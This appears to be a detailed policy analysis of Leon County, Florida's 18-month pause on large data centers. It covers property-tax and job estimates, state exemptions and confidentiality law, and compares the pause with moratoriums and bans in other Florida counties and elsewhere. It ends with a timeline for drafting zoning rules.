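When Citrus County, north of Tampa, adopted a 12-month pause, Jenn Pellegrino, president of the advocacy group Defend Forgotten America Action, objected that it "would shut the door on billions of dollars in private investment". She also predicted the loss of hundreds of high-paying jobs and new tax revenue, according to The Floridian's *Citrus County Issues Moratorium on Data Centers to Consider Pros & Cons*. States that offer incentives to data centers hope for similar benefits, according to Pew research cited in WTXL's *Leon County commissioners to weigh one-year moratorium on large-scale data centers*.

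The tax argument for data centers is stronger in Leon than in most counties. The state government and three public colleges and universities have a lot of property there, which is exempt from property tax but needs county services. Property tax supplies about 60 percent of the county's budget, more than in a typical Florida county, according to Tallahassee Reports' *Leon County Commission Addresses Budget Issues*. A data center adds a lot of taxable property but few residents who need ambulances or libraries.

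The county may also soon lose much of its current revenue. On November 3, Florida voters voted on a constitutional amendment to raise the homestead exemption, which reduces the taxable value of owner-occupied homes, to $250,000. The amendment needed 60 percent to pass, and the result is unconfirmed. Leon County's *Understanding Local Impact of the November Property Tax Amendment* (2026) estimates that the amendment and a related limit on other assessments would cost the county $70.7 million a year out of $235.4 million. After paying for the sheriff and other obligations, the county would have about $3.5 million of property tax left for everything else. The larger exemption wouldn't reduce a data center's tax bill, because it applies only to homesteads.

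The best evidence that data centers can support a local budget comes from Virginia. The state's audit commission found that they supplied between less than 1 percent and 31 percent of local revenue in five places with established data center industries. Leon County would have trouble reaching the top of that range because Virginia localities can tax computers at a higher rate than buildings, while a Florida county has to use the same rate for both.

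### Construction jobs and permanent jobs

Most of the jobs come during construction. The Virginia commission found that a typical 250,000-square-foot data center had about 1,500 workers on site at the busiest point of construction and about 50 full-time workers once it opened, roughly half of them contractors.

A 50 MW site might need one or two buildings of that size, which is the basis for the estimate of 50 to 100 permanent jobs. Leon County has more than 100,000 workers, so 100 new jobs would increase employment by less than 0.1 percent. Pellegrino's "hundreds" of jobs would be realistic for a campus with several buildings, or for a smaller site if she was counting construction workers.

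Building a large data center would bring business to local electricians, hotels and restaurants for a year or two. Contractors often bring in specialized crews, so it is unclear how much of the construction work would go to Leon County residents.

A data center could also use electricity that another employer needs. A 50 MW site alone would push the city utility below its summer reserve target, so a factory that came later might have to wait for new capacity. Factories usually employ far more people per megawatt than data centers do.

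### How the county would tax it

Florida counties tax land and buildings as real property, and business equipment, including computers, as tangible personal property. The county property appraiser estimates what each was worth on January 1, subtracts any exemptions and applies the tax rate. For equipment, appraisers normally start with the purchase price and reduce it each year using a depreciation table. Computers lose value quickly, so the tax on them can fall by more than half within a few years.

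One mill is $1 of tax per $1,000 of taxable value. Leon's countywide property tax rate for the 2025–26 budget year was 8.3144 mills, according to Leon County's *County Earns 36th Consecutive Distinguished Budget Presentation Award*. The county's revenue figures imply another 0.75 mills for emergency medical services. Together, these rates raise about $9,064 per $1 million of taxable property.

The cost of a data center is much less certain. A low figure comes from Florida's original sales-tax exemption, which required an investment of at least $150 million and a capacity of at least 15 MW, or $10 million per megawatt. That was a legal minimum, not a cost estimate, and it is probably too low for a site full of AI chips. A high figure comes from Jensen Huang, chief executive of Nvidia, a chipmaker that benefits when investors expect high spending. He told investors in August 2025 that AI data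 centers cost $50 million to $60 million per megawatt, with about $35 million of that going to Nvidia.

For a 50 MW site, those figures give a total cost of $500 million to $2.75 billion, using the middle of Huang's range:

| | Lower cost | Higher cost |
|---|---|---|
| Land, buildings, power and cooling | $250 million | $1 billion |
| Computers | $250 million | $1.75 billion |
| County tax in year 1 | $4.1 million | $21.8 million |
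| County tax in year 3 | $3.2 million | $15.4 million |
| County tax in year 5 | $2.5 million | $10.7 million |

The example assumes that:

- the appraiser values the land and buildings at cost, and their value doesn't change
- computers lose a fifth of their original price each year until they reach 10 percent of it
- the owner buys all the computers at once and gets no property tax exemption
- in the lower-cost case, computers make up half the investment

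Leon's actual depreciation table is unconfirmed.

The cost per megawatt affects the result most. It accounts for the whole fivefold difference between the two columns in the first year, and about three-fifths of that difference comes from the computers. The owner's replacement schedule matters second most. If the owner of the higher-cost site replaced all the computers at the same price after five years, the tax would return to $21.8 million. If the owner kept the old ones, it would stay near $10.7 million.

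The first-year tax would equal 1 to 5 percent of the $420.8 million preliminary budget for 2026–27 reported in Tallahassee Reports' *Leon County Begins Budget Planning for Potential $71 Million Revenue Loss*. It would replace between about 6 percent and almost a third of the revenue that the homestead amendment could remove. A budget that relied on the first-year amount would have a shortfall by the third year.

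Schools would also collect tax. WTXL's *Leon County School Board approves tentative 2026-27 budget in a 4-1 vote* reports a proposed rate of 5.343 mills, which would make the first-year school tax bill $2.4 million to $12.8 million. Leon's schools would gain much less than that, because Florida's funding formula generally gives less state aid to districts that can raise more themselves.

The county could also give up its share of the tax through an exemption. Florida law lets counties exempt a new business's buildings and equipment from county property tax if local voters have authorized such exemptions. An exemption can generally last up to 10 years, or up to 20 for a data center. Whether Leon County now has this authority is unconfirmed. A full exemption would eliminate nearly all the tax in the table, leaving only the tax on the land.

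Mike Fasano, the tax collector in Pasco County, told Axios that any revenue has to be weighed against the risk of higher electricity costs. In the earlier example of city utility bills, an increase of $31 a year per customer would total about $3.9 million, almost as much as the lower-cost site's first-year county tax.

### Would a 50 MW site qualify for the sales-tax exemption?

No. Florida exempts qualifying data centers from sales tax on construction materials, computers, cooling systems and electricity, but only very large ones. Sutton, in *Florida Sales Tax Data Center Exemption Under Section 212.08(5)(r)*, lists the main requirements, which a site must meet within five years of starting construction:

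- at least $150 million of investment
- at least 100 MW of capacity reserved for computers
- at least 1 MW of that capacity for each owner or tenant

The 100 MW minimum excludes power for cooling and lighting. A site that drew 120 MW and used a fifth of it for cooling and lighting would have only 96 MW for computers, so it would not qualify. A campus could open at 50 MW and still qualify if it reached 100 MW within the five years.

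In 2025, legislators raised the capacity requirement from 15 MW. They also extended the application deadline from June 30, 2027 to June 30, 2037, according to the Florida Senate's summary. The Florida House of Representatives' *Final Bill Analysis* (2025) lists the effect on revenue as "indeterminate". The Florida Senate's *2026-E Summary of Legislation Passed* (2026), which covers this year's tax law, mentions no further change.

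At the state's 6 percent sales tax rate, the owner of a 50 MW site would owe $15 million on $250 million of computers, or $105 million on $1.75 billion. Most of that money would go to the state, so Leon would gain little from it directly. But the tax gives developers a strong reason to build a site large enough to qualify for Florida's exemption, or to choose a state where an exemption is easier to get.

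The larger site would be hard for Tallahassee to supply. The smallest site that qualified for Florida's tax break would draw about 125 MW if computers used four-fifths of its electricity. Adding that to the city utility's 2030 forecast would cut the utility's reserve in an ordinary summer to about 2 percent, far below its target. The utility therefore could not serve the project most likely to get the tax break without major new capacity or an agreement to cut power at peak times.

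### What a company can keep secret

A company considering a Florida location can ask an economic development agency to keep its plans confidential, as long as it asks in writing before signing an incentive agreement. The plans then stay out of public records for 12 months, or until someone discloses them. Most companies can get another 12 months if they are still considering the move, but the Legislature removed that extension for data centers in SB 484.

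The pause is longer than the confidentiality period, but this helps residents only if a company requests confidentiality early. A request made on the day of the October 2026 vote would expire in October 2027, about six months before the pause ends. A company that waited until May 2027 to make its request could keep its plans confidential until after the pause ended.

Senators had wanted to go further. An earlier version of the Florida Legislature's SB 484 would have barred state and local agencies from signing nondisclosure agreements that kept information about a possible data center from the public. It would have voided such agreements and allowed fines of up to $1,000. The fine would have been small for a county, but a company would have had little reason to ask for an agreement it couldn't enforce.

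House members removed the ban in the last week of the session. The sponsor, Senator Bryan Avila, said he would return to the issue next session and mentioned "potential constitutional questions" about the agreements, according to the Miami Herald's *How Florida aims to protect consumers from data centers. See the details*. Avila also sponsored a bill to exempt companies' plans to locate data centers from public records rules. That bill died on March 13, according to the Florida Senate's *CS/SB 1118* (2026).

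Leon officials can therefore still sign nondisclosure agreements, although a contract alone can't override Florida's public records law. The county could decide not to sign them. In July, a letter to Putnam County's commissioners proposed such a ban there, along with a committee to study how data centers affect the tax base.

### What does an 18-month delay cost?

The county loses data center revenue only if a developer would have applied during the pause. The loss then depends on whether that developer waits or leaves.

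Over five years, the two sites in the tax example would pay the county an average of $3.2 million and $15.7 million a year. An 18-month delay would cost the county about $4.8 million for the first site or $23.6 million for the second. If the pause had a one-in-ten chance of delaying such a project, the expected cost would be roughly $0.5 million to $2.4 million. The one-in-ten figure is invented and may be too high for Leon.

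The pause could also delay a project by less than 18 months. A developer can still look for land, negotiate with a utility and commission studies during the pause, and a large site may have to wait for new power equipment anyway.

Losing a project permanently would cost the county much more: $3.2 million to $15.7 million every year for as long as the site would have operated. The Chamber chair's worry about seeming "closed for business" is serious if the pause leads to such a loss.

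There is little evidence on how often data center pauses drive investment away. No known study has measured this, and most of Florida's pauses are only months old. Pellegrino's warning about Citrus County was an advocate's prediction. Madison County's official estimate of businesses' direct compliance costs, in the *Regular Meeting Jul 08 2026 Agenda*, was "None", but a company can lose a profitable project without having any compliance costs.

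Simply comparing counties with and without pauses wouldn't settle the question either. Counties often adopt pauses because developers are already interested in them, so counties with pauses might attract more data centers than others even if the pauses drove some away. A useful study would have to compare counties that had similar land, power supplies and developer interest before any of them adopted a pause.

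One financial benefit of waiting is that Leon's commissioners could see an independent study of large data centers, including their effects on local tax revenue, before they vote. SB 484 requires the study by July 1, 2027. Staff will probably owe commissioners draft rules about two weeks later, so staff may have time to use only the main findings, but commissioners could read the whole study.

The county could lose more jobs if the pause also stops factories, as the ordinance's title suggests. A factory that used 50 MW might employ several hundred people. No such factory is known to have considered Leon County, but the county would probably lose more permanent jobs by turning one away than by turning away a data center that used as much power.

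## How does the pause compare with others in Florida and the country?

Most Florida pauses last a year, so Leon County's 18 months is unusually long. Its threshold, probably 50 MW, is among the highest in the state, so Leon may still accept projects that some other counties have stopped. Several of those counties were responding to a particular project, but Leon had no known project.

### Ten Florida measures

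In its August staff report, Palm Beach County listed ten local governments that it said had already adopted pauses. Some of the list was premature or out of date. Leon had not yet adopted its pause, and Jackson and Walton counties, both listed with one-year pauses, had turned to permanent bans. This table updates the list for Leon, Citrus, Pasco and Bay counties and adds five other counties and the city of Lakeland:

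| Place | Adopted in 2026 | Length | Threshold | Projects already pending | Did a project prompt it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leon | October 13 | 18 months | Probably 50 MW | Unconfirmed | None known |
| Citrus | May | 1 year | None | Apparently exempt | Yes, an industrial park rezoning |
| Pasco | July 14 | 1 year | 2.5 MW | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
| Bay | Unconfirmed | 6 months | 5 MW | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
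| Hernando | June 23 | 1 year | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | None reported |
| DeSoto | July 28 | 1 year | None reported | Exempt | Yes, DCIP Group's campus |
| Madison | July 22 | Until June 15, 2027 | 50 MW | Paused | None known |
| Palm Beach | September 24 | 1 year | 50 MW | Exempt if complete | Yes, "Project Tango" |
| Orange | Vote unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
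| Lakeland (city) | July or later | 1 year | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Yes, "Project Swan" |

The Madison and Palm Beach details come from drafts, which commissioners may have changed before the final votes. *County Commission passes data center moratorium* (Patrick) reports a unanimous vote in Madison, and *Palm Beach County commissioners unanimously approve moratorium on new hyperscale AI data* (Dorsainvil, 2026) reports one in Palm Beach.

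The rows for Bay and Orange counties are the least certain. In June, Bay's commissioners passed a resolution telling staff to study large data centers and propose any rules the county needed, possibly including a pause, according to LCP News' *County Commission Takes Vote on Resolution Concerning Data Centers*. Only Palm Beach's list shows that a six-month pause followed. Pedersen (2026) wrote in *Orange County plans a moratorium on AI data centers* that Orange was "on track" to adopt a pause in September.

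At least 13 of Florida's 67 counties have adopted pauses. Besides Leon and six others in the table, they include Clay, Nassau and four more:

- Sarasota County commissioners voted 5–0 for one year, according to Business Observer's *Sarasota County bans data center applications for one year*.
- Flagler County also chose one year, Observer Local News' *Flagler County approves one-year data center moratorium* reported.
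- St. Johns County's one-year pause, approved by early November, covers medium-sized data centers as well as large ones, according to WOKV's *St. Johns Commissioners place moratorium on data centers* (2026).
- Lake County extended an existing pause through June 2027, according to WDBO's *Lake County extends data center moratorium through June 2027* (2026).

The total rises to 16 if Palm Beach's list is right about Bay, Holmes and Miami-Dade.

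Flagler County's pause, like Leon's, does not apply inside city limits. The city of Palm Coast had recently approved a landing station for undersea cables, and Flagler official Pennington said at the county's meeting that the city should join the county in doing research first.

### Why most pauses last a year

Legal advice explains at least some of the one-year pauses. Hernando's county attorney, Jon Jouben, told commissioners that a ban would be a "taking" under the Bert Harris Act but a moratorium of a year or less would not, Safuto reports in *Hernando commission approves 365-day data center moratorium*. DeSoto's attorney also recommended a limit of one year. Leon's commissioners accepted slightly more legal risk by choosing a pause six months longer.

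Those months may be valuable because Leon's pause, which lasts until April 2028, will still be in place when the state's independent study of large data centers is due on July 1, 2027, and when SB 180's restrictions on stricter land rules end on October 1, 2027. The Citrus, Hernando and Madison pauses are set to end before the study is due, and the Pasco and DeSoto pauses will end before the restrictions do. Unless SB 484 overrides SB 180, those five counties may have to extend their pauses or go without new rules for a few months.

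Not every pause has a firm end date, though. Madison's is due to last just under 11 months, but the draft in the Madison County Board of County Commissioners' *Regular Meeting* (2026) lets commissioners extend it by up to 90 days at a time, as often as they like. Each extension needs only a written resolution finding that the original reasons still apply, that staff are making reasonable progress and that they need more time. Three full extensions would make Madison's pause longer than Leon's. According to Palm Beach's list, Miami-Dade's pause has no end date and lasts until the county adopts data center rules.

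### What does a 50 MW threshold let through?

A site just below 50 MW can use nearly 20 times as much power as one just below Pasco's 2.5 MW threshold. This table shows the largest site each threshold would let through, and what that site would do to the Tallahassee utility's reserve in an ordinary summer in 2030:

| Threshold | Where | Homes that would use as much electricity | Tallahassee's reserve with the site |
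|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 MW | Pasco | 1,700 | 23% |
| 5 MW | Bay | 3,300 | 22% |
| 10 MW | Savannah, Georgia (draft) | 6,600 | 21% |
| 25 MW | Montgomery County, Maryland | 17,000 | 18% |
| 50 MW | Madison, Palm Beach and probably Leon | 33,000 | 14% |

The utility's target is 17 percent, which leaves room for about 31 MW of new demand. A 45 MW data center would push the utility below its target, and Leon's pause probably wouldn't stop such a data center. This is the best argument for a lower threshold in Leon, at least for sites the city utility would serve.

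A higher threshold benefits developers of smaller data centers. In Pasco, one such developer, Miltenberger, asked the county to use the state's 50 MW threshold, which would have exempted his project from the county's pause. He said his site had no neighbors and would bring the county $3 million a year in tax, according to Tampa Bay Beacons (2026). He also appeared to think the site already had the right zoning. A county official, Engel, replied that staff would refuse him a permit because the project was a data center.

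Pasco County's commission chair, Jack Mariano, called its pause "rock solid" (Cotey, 2026, *Pasco unanimously adopts moratorium on data centers*). He was probably too confident, because SB 484 preserves local authority only over customers of 50 MW or more. Leon's threshold stops fewer projects than Pasco's pause but is easier to defend.

A low threshold can also stop facilities that few people object to. Commissioners in Durham County, North Carolina, considered banning all data centers but worried about the effect on companies that wanted to build or expand small ones, particularly around Research Triangle Park. They adopted a nine-month pause that exempts smaller sites, according to Durham County's *Board of County Commissioners Issue Temporary Moratorium*. Leon County has a similar reason for caution because state agencies and universities in Tallahassee also need computing.

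Opponents of large data centers disagree about small ones. DeeVon Quirolo of the Sierra Club, an environmental group, urged Hernando County to allow small data centers that use solar power and closed-loop cooling. In Escambia County, resident Brandy Johnson told commissioners that a 50 MW threshold "simply isn't enough" and asked for protection from smaller sites too, WUWF (2026) reported.

Counties also differ on whether to include other heavy users of electricity. The title of Leon's ordinance appears to include factories, and Pasco's proposal also covered "large load customers", according to Tampa Bay Beacons (2026). Madison's first draft covered any building, or part of one, that held computers for storing or processing large amounts of data. The revised draft covers only data centers of 50 MW or more, so it leaves out factories.

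### Jackson County replaced its pause with a ban

Jackson's commissioners moved forward with a one-year pause to study data centers, but two weeks later, on June 9, they voted 5–0 to drop it and pursue a permanent ban, according to Foster Folly News (2026).

Jackson County's ban covers data centers, their accessory structures and affiliated businesses, and was to take effect on June 23, according to WUSF's *Data centers in Jackson County are officially banned* (2026). WUSF treated the June vote as final, but Foster Folly News expected a last hearing and vote on June 23. The result of that hearing is unconfirmed, though the county very probably has a ban.

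Some residents told WUSF that commissioners had decided too quickly. Elijah Simmons, who opposed data centers, objected mainly to the water used in evaporative cooling. A limit on water use would have met his objection and still allowed a site with dry cooling, but commissioners would have needed the study they abandoned to write one. But a ban requires no technical standards and little staff time, and it gave residents a quick answer about a development proposed by a company that nobody had publicly identified.

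Leon could still end up with a ban, but its commissioners have at least given staff a year to study the subject first.

### DeSoto County exempted the project behind the protests

In March, DeSoto's commissioners rezoned 34 acres at a closed power plant for DCIP Group, which plans to build its first data center there. The company then applied to rezone more than 800 additional acres. It hopes to build more than a dozen data centers on 1,300 acres, according to Suncoast Searchlight.

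The county's planning commission recommended a two-year pause that included those applications. County commissioners instead followed their attorney's advice to exempt the pending applications and limit the pause to one year. The pause therefore does not apply to DCIP, which residents had filled meetings to oppose.

The exemption is only a partial defeat for them, because the rezonings still need the commissioners' approval. But commissioners would be deciding on one of the largest projects in the state without any local rules for data centers, which is the problem a pause is supposed to prevent.

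Madison's draft, by contrast, stops work on pending applications as well as new ones, but a developer can pay $350 to ask for a hardship exception. Commissioners would consider any permits the developer already had, the money it had spent, its contracts and loans, and whether it could still earn a reasonable return on the land. This protects a developer with a lot at stake without exempting everyone who filed early. However, Madison's staff expected the pause to affect no businesses, so the county risked little by being strict.

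The project that prompted Palm Beach County's pause, code-named Project Tango, was much bigger. Its developer asked for 600 MW, according to WLRN's *Palm Beach County commissioners put a halt on massive artificial intelligence data* (2026). That is about four-fifths of the Tallahassee utility's summer capacity. Under the draft, Palm Beach staff would keep reviewing Project Tango only if its application was complete before the pause took effect. Whether it was complete by then is unconfirmed.

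Commissioner Sachs complained that the county did not know who owned Project Tango and asked for a rule requiring disclosure. Staff agreed to consider one but warned that it might conflict with the state's confidentiality law. Madison's draft has a narrower rule that may avoid this conflict. It requires applicants to say in writing if they intend to build a data center, but not who owns it, and lets the county deny the application of anyone who hides that intention. Leon could copy this rule to help staff recognize data centers that developers describe as warehouses.

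### Lakeland found gaps in its code

In Lakeland, between Tampa and Orlando, a developer proposed Project Swan, a 600,000-square-foot data center on 60.5 undeveloped acres. Residents objected to its water and electricity use, noise, traffic, and closeness to homes. LkldNow reported that city staff had no rules specific to data centers when they reviewed the plans.

In June, Lakeland's city commission told its attorney to draft a one-year pause, according to Tampa Bay 28's *Lakeland begins drafting one-year moratorium for large-scale data centers*, and it later adopted one. Commissioner Stephanie Madden compared data centers to million-square-foot warehouses, 5G equipment and tiny homes, which had all arrived before the city had rules for them. She said the city could end the pause early if it finished its rules.

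Lakeland's experience supports Leon County's decision to set its rules before anyone applies to build a large data center. Lakeland's Project Swan would have about 9,900 square feet of floor space per acre. That is half the limit in Tallahassee's M-1 district, so the district's ordinary limit on building size would not have stopped a similar project there.

But Lakeland's existing process had some effect. Staff sent the developer 13 pages of comments, and the developer canceled its next review meeting to consider them. The project was still active in June, and it is unconfirmed whether the pause applies to it.

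Nobody had announced a data center in Citrus County when commissioners approved a pause, but Deltona Corporation wanted to rezone nearly 800 acres to expand an industrial park, which could eventually have allowed data centers, according to Tampa Bay 28. The pause covers new rezoning applications, according to FOX 13's *Citrus County Commission unanimously approves yearlong freeze on new AI data center*, so Deltona's earlier application appears to be exempt.

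### Wakulla and the counties that chose bans

Commissioners in Wakulla County, Leon's southern neighbor, told staff on June 15 to draft a data center ban and planned public hearings, WTXL reported, but no record of a final vote has turned up. A ban there would not protect Wakulla Springs from a data center in Leon, whose wells draw on the same aquifer as the springs, so Wakulla residents also have an interest in Leon's rules.

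Several other counties have chosen bans or moved toward them, despite doubts about whether Florida law allows them:

- **Walton.** The ordinance, published by Walton County, adds a section on "Prohibited Development" to the land code, for projects it describes as "contrary and repugnant" to the public's interests.
- **Escambia.** In September, commissioners declined to schedule hearings on a pause because they considered data centers already banned, according to *Escambia Commissioners Stand Firm On Existing Data Center Ban* (2026).
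- **Volusia.** In August, council members were considering a six-month pause when they told staff to draft a complete ban on large data centers instead. They were due to vote on it on October 20, according to WFTV's *Volusia County decides on ban for large-scale AI data centers* (2026), but the result is unconfirmed.

Volusia County's ban would affect only one 40-acre parcel because it applies only outside city limits, according to the Daytona Chamber's *County Council Update* (2026). The chamber, a business group, also wrote that it was unclear whether such bans are legal. Leon's pause may also affect few sites, since a large data center needs a lot of land near high-capacity power lines, but nobody has published a count.

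### The national picture

Leon's 18-month pause is less unusual outside Florida. Montgomery County, Maryland, also chose 18 months, with a threshold of 25 MW for a facility or group of facilities, according to S&P Global (2026). Florida's definition does not count facilities as a group, so an owner with two 30 MW sites could fall outside it. Nearby Prince George's County chose two years. Its council chair, Krystal Oriadha, wanted a full ban and called the pause a compromise, Spotlight PA (2026) reported.

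Savannah's draft would also prevent owners from getting around a pause by converting warehouses and industrial buildings of 200,000 square feet or more into data centers. Officials in Lexington, Kentucky, recently extended a pause to October 2027, according to the city's *Data Centers in Lexington* (2026). The number of local pauses nationwide is unconfirmed.

Public opinion favors restrictions. In the 2026 Gallup poll that WTXL cited, about seven in ten Americans opposed AI data centers in their area. That doesn't mean they think the country should build fewer, and it doesn't show how Leon residents would weigh a particular project that came with tax revenue and limits on water use.

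Voters confirmed that opposition on November 3, three weeks after Leon's vote. CNBC counted 41 local ballot measures on data centers in 10 states, and voters sided against data centers in nearly all of them, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). Capital B reported in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026) that the industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota. These results are stronger evidence than a poll because voters were making real decisions. But such measures tend to reach the ballot where opponents are already organized, so the results probably overstate opposition nationwide.

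### How the industry has responded

The Data Center Coalition, the industry's main US trade group, says its members are committed to paying the full cost of their electricity service. Doing so would address the complaint about household bills, but not those about water, noise or land. In Leon County, that commitment would have to be part of a contract, because the state's full-cost rule doesn't cover the city utility or Talquin.

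Developers in Florida have mostly answered objections one project at a time. The developer DCIP says it will use acoustic modeling to limit noise and reclaimed water where it can. Its chief executive, Jon Brown, told Suncoast Searchlight that its DeSoto project might use anywhere from no water to 3 million gallons a day, which is about an eighth of what Tallahassee's wells pump. With a range that wide, a county could not judge the project's effect on its water supply until the company chose a cooling design.

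Other developers have asked for narrower restrictions, as Miltenberger did in Pasco, or have sued. By July, AI companies and investors had also provided millions of dollars in support for Byron Donalds, then the leading Republican candidate for governor, according to Suncoast Searchlight. That support may have had little to do with data centers, but state politicians matter to them because the state can limit what counties can restrict.

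## What must the county settle before the pause ends?

By April 2028, Leon County must decide which data centers need special rules, where they may go and what their developers must prove before building. Eighteen months is probably enough time to change the zoning code, but it is barely enough to change the comprehensive plan as well, because SB 180 may keep commissioners from starting either change before October 2027.

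### The calendar to April 2028

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| March 2, 2027 | Florida legislators begin their 2027 session |
| July 1, 2027 | The state's study of large data centers is due |
| July 14, 2027 | Staff's draft rules are due, if their 12 months began with the July 2026 vote |
| October 1, 2027 | SB 180's limits on stricter land rules end |
| Early 2028 | Legislators meet again |
| April 13–23, 2028 | The pause ends |

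No work on the rules since the October vote is publicly known. Leon County's agendas for November 17 and December 8 list no item on data centers, though staff could be working on the rules without an agenda item. The December agenda includes a request for a March 9 hearing on "Tier 1" amendments to the Land Development Code. Their contents are unconfirmed, but the county plans only one hearing on them. Two hearings are required to change which uses a zone allows, so these amendments probably don't include data center rules.

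The Office of Program Policy Analysis and Government Accountability, the Legislature's research office, is responsible for the state study. It must contract for an independent study and may hire universities or nonprofit research groups. The contractor's name is unconfirmed.

The Florida Legislature asked for recommendations on where to put large data centers and how to reduce any harm they cause. Those recommendations would help Leon's staff with two of their hardest questions. But a statewide study is unlikely to show whether Tallahassee's utility can spare 50 MW, and SB 484 doesn't require counties to follow the recommendations.

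State law could also change while the county is working. Florida TaxWatch's *2026 Florida Legislative Session* (2026) predicts that legislators will probably revisit SB 484. The bill passed 31–6 in the Senate and 92–16 in the House, according to FSU College of Law's *Florida's New Data Center Framework*, so regulating data centers has plenty of support in the legislature. Legislators will have the study by their 2028 session, when Leon may be holding its own hearings.

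Legislators could also extend SB 180's restrictions. Winter Park, a city near Orlando, has allowed for that in its code, part of which expires on October 1, 2027, unless they do, according to Zoneomics' *Chapter 38*.

### Is 18 months long enough?

A change to the comprehensive plan takes longer than a change to the zoning code. According to Alachua County, a plan amendment goes through a planning commission hearing, a county commission hearing to send it to the state, a state review, and a final hearing. Under Florida's usual process, state agencies have 30 days to comment, and the amendment takes effect no sooner than 31 days after the state confirms that it has the complete adopted version.

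Working back from April 13, 2028, and assuming one regular commission meeting a month, these are roughly the latest dates that would work:

| Step | Zoning code only | Comprehensive plan too |
|---|---|---|
| Commissioners take up the draft | December 2027 | October 2027 |
| Planning commission hearing | January 2028 | November 2027 |
| First county commission hearing | February 2028 | December 2027 |
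| State agencies comment | Not needed | January 2028 |
| Final hearing and vote | March 2028 | February 2028 |

If commissioners wait for SB 180's limits to end, they will have about two months to spare for the code changes and none for the plan amendment. One postponed hearing could push the amendment past the end of the pause, and so could a legal challenge, which can keep an amendment from taking effect until the case is over. Extra meetings would help, and commissioners held two in August 2026.

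The county also shares the plan with Tallahassee, and the two governments have had trouble keeping to one schedule. In July 2025, county commissioners delayed adopting a rewrite of the plan until 2026 to match the city's timetable. In August, the city reversed course and scheduled its own hearing for September, according to 1000 Friends of Florida (2025). According to the City of Tallahassee's guide to plan amendments, a commission must initiate any change to the plan's text, and the change then goes through the annual cycle. A change that missed the August 2026 deadline may therefore already be too late.

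The safest course is to change the code first. Leon County requires its code to be consistent with its comprehensive plan, but a plan that doesn't mention data centers probably doesn't conflict with rules limiting them. The county should eventually amend the plan too, particularly if it wants to prohibit some projects. SB 484 requires the state to refuse a water permit for a use that local "zoning regulations and comprehensive plan" prohibit, and a developer could argue that "and" means both documents must prohibit it.

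Commissioners could also start hearings before October. Palm Beach County's staff concluded that neither that county's pause nor any later data center rules would conflict with SB 180, because legislators passed SB 484 after it. If Leon's attorney agrees, hearings could begin in summer 2027, but the new rules would then face the same legal uncertainty as the pause.

A hurricane could disrupt either schedule. SB 180's permanent storm rule also bars the counties it covers from adopting stricter plans and codes for a year after landfall. If a storm in September 2027 triggered that rule for Leon, the county might have to wait until September 2028, five months after the pause ends, to adopt its data center rules or extend the pause. Its main legal argument for acting sooner would rest on SB 484.

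### What happened in Athens and Lexington

Athens-Clarke County, Georgia, adopted its first rules about four months after its pause began in December 2025. Its planning commission took comments on a draft in February. In March, the mayor and commissioners extended the pause to June 5 and held the draft back for possible revisions. They adopted it on April 7, according to Grady Newsource's *Athens Mayor, Commissioners To Decide Future Of Data Center Moratorium* (2026).

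Athens's proposed rules required closed-loop cooling and, for data centers over 5 MW, clean energy generated on site. On the day they adopted the rules, commissioners asked the planning commission to draft several more, including size limits, a 500-foot setback from property lines and a required closure plan. It is unconfirmed whether Athens adopted those later rules.

Leon could also adopt basic rules first and add to them later, but this could end the pause before the remaining rules are ready. Some pauses, including Clay County's, end early if new rules take effect, so Leon would need to check its ordinance for a similar provision before trying this.

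Lexington, Kentucky, needed more time. On June 9, 2026, its council adopted a pause until October 31 and told its planning commission to draft zoning changes, according to LexingtonKY.news' *Council temporarily halts data center development in Fayette County* (2026). In October, after hearing from dozens of speakers, the council extended the pause by a year. The pause will therefore last almost 17 months, close to the 18 that Leon chose at the start.

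The council also advanced a change that removes "computer and data processing centers" as a main use in several zones, and asked the planning commission to consider a separate data center zone. Removing the use helps protect those zones even after the pause ends. Leon can't copy that step directly, because county staff found that its code doesn't address data centers.

Athens and Lexington have merged city and county governments, so their rules cover nearly all the land in their counties. But Leon County's rules would not apply inside Tallahassee's city limits.

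We found no well-documented case of a place that let its pause lapse and then approved a large data center. Most pauses are too new for this to have happened. The closest example is the Texas county that repealed its moratorium after a $100 million lawsuit, but we have not confirmed whether the developer went on to build there.

Palm Beach County's one-year pause ends in September 2027, so its rules may give Leon a Florida example before Leon's own hearings.

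### Which data centers should the rules cover?

Pasco County's planning director, David Engel, wanted to define large data centers before the county allowed any (Newborn, 2026, *A one-year moratorium is placed on data centers in Pasco County*). Leon County should do the same, since every other rule depends on the definition.

The state's 50 MW threshold is the easiest to defend, but it would allow sites that could push the city utility below its reserve target. Once SB 180's limits end, Leon County could choose a lower threshold, such as 30 MW, with less legal risk.

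Any threshold encourages developers to stay just below it. The county could make this harder by counting neighboring buildings under common control as one site and by counting the full planned load of a project built in stages. Each approval could also set a maximum load and require another hearing before the owner exceeds it.

### Allowed zones or case-by-case approval?

If the code lists data centers as a permitted use in a zone, a developer who meets the written standards can expect approval. The process is quick and predictable, but if the standards miss a problem, staff may have no way to refuse a project over it.

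Under case-by-case approval, which many codes call a conditional use, commissioners can set conditions for a particular site. Florida courts generally treat these decisions more like a judge's ruling than a vote on policy. Commissioners would need evidence to deny a project, and residents' dislike of it would not be enough.

A separate data center zone, like the one Lexington is considering, could keep large sites near high-capacity power lines and away from areas that drain quickly to Wakulla Springs. Mapping the zone before anyone proposes a project could raise land prices there and worry neighbors. If the county created the zone without mapping it, each developer would have to request a rezoning.

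Minimum standards combined with case-by-case approval would probably work best for Leon, because staff are writing the rules without a real project to test them on.

### Distance from homes and noise limits

A required distance reduces noise and keeps large buildings from looming over homes. It also increases the amount of land a developer needs. This table shows the smallest square site for a one-story building 500 feet on each side, and the noise at the property line from cooling equipment that measures 65 decibels at 100 feet:

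| Distance from building to property line | Smallest site | Noise at the line |
|---|---|---|
| 200 feet | 19 acres | 59 decibels |
| 500 feet | 52 acres | 51 decibels |
| 1,000 feet | 143 acres | 45 decibels |

The noise figures assume that the equipment stands at the edge of the building and nothing blocks the sound. A site with more equipment would be louder, so distance alone can't guarantee quiet. Requiring a long distance could also push developers toward rural land, where they may need new power lines.

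Measuring from the property line also protects neighbors who haven't built yet. If the county measured from existing homes, a house built later could be much closer to the data center.

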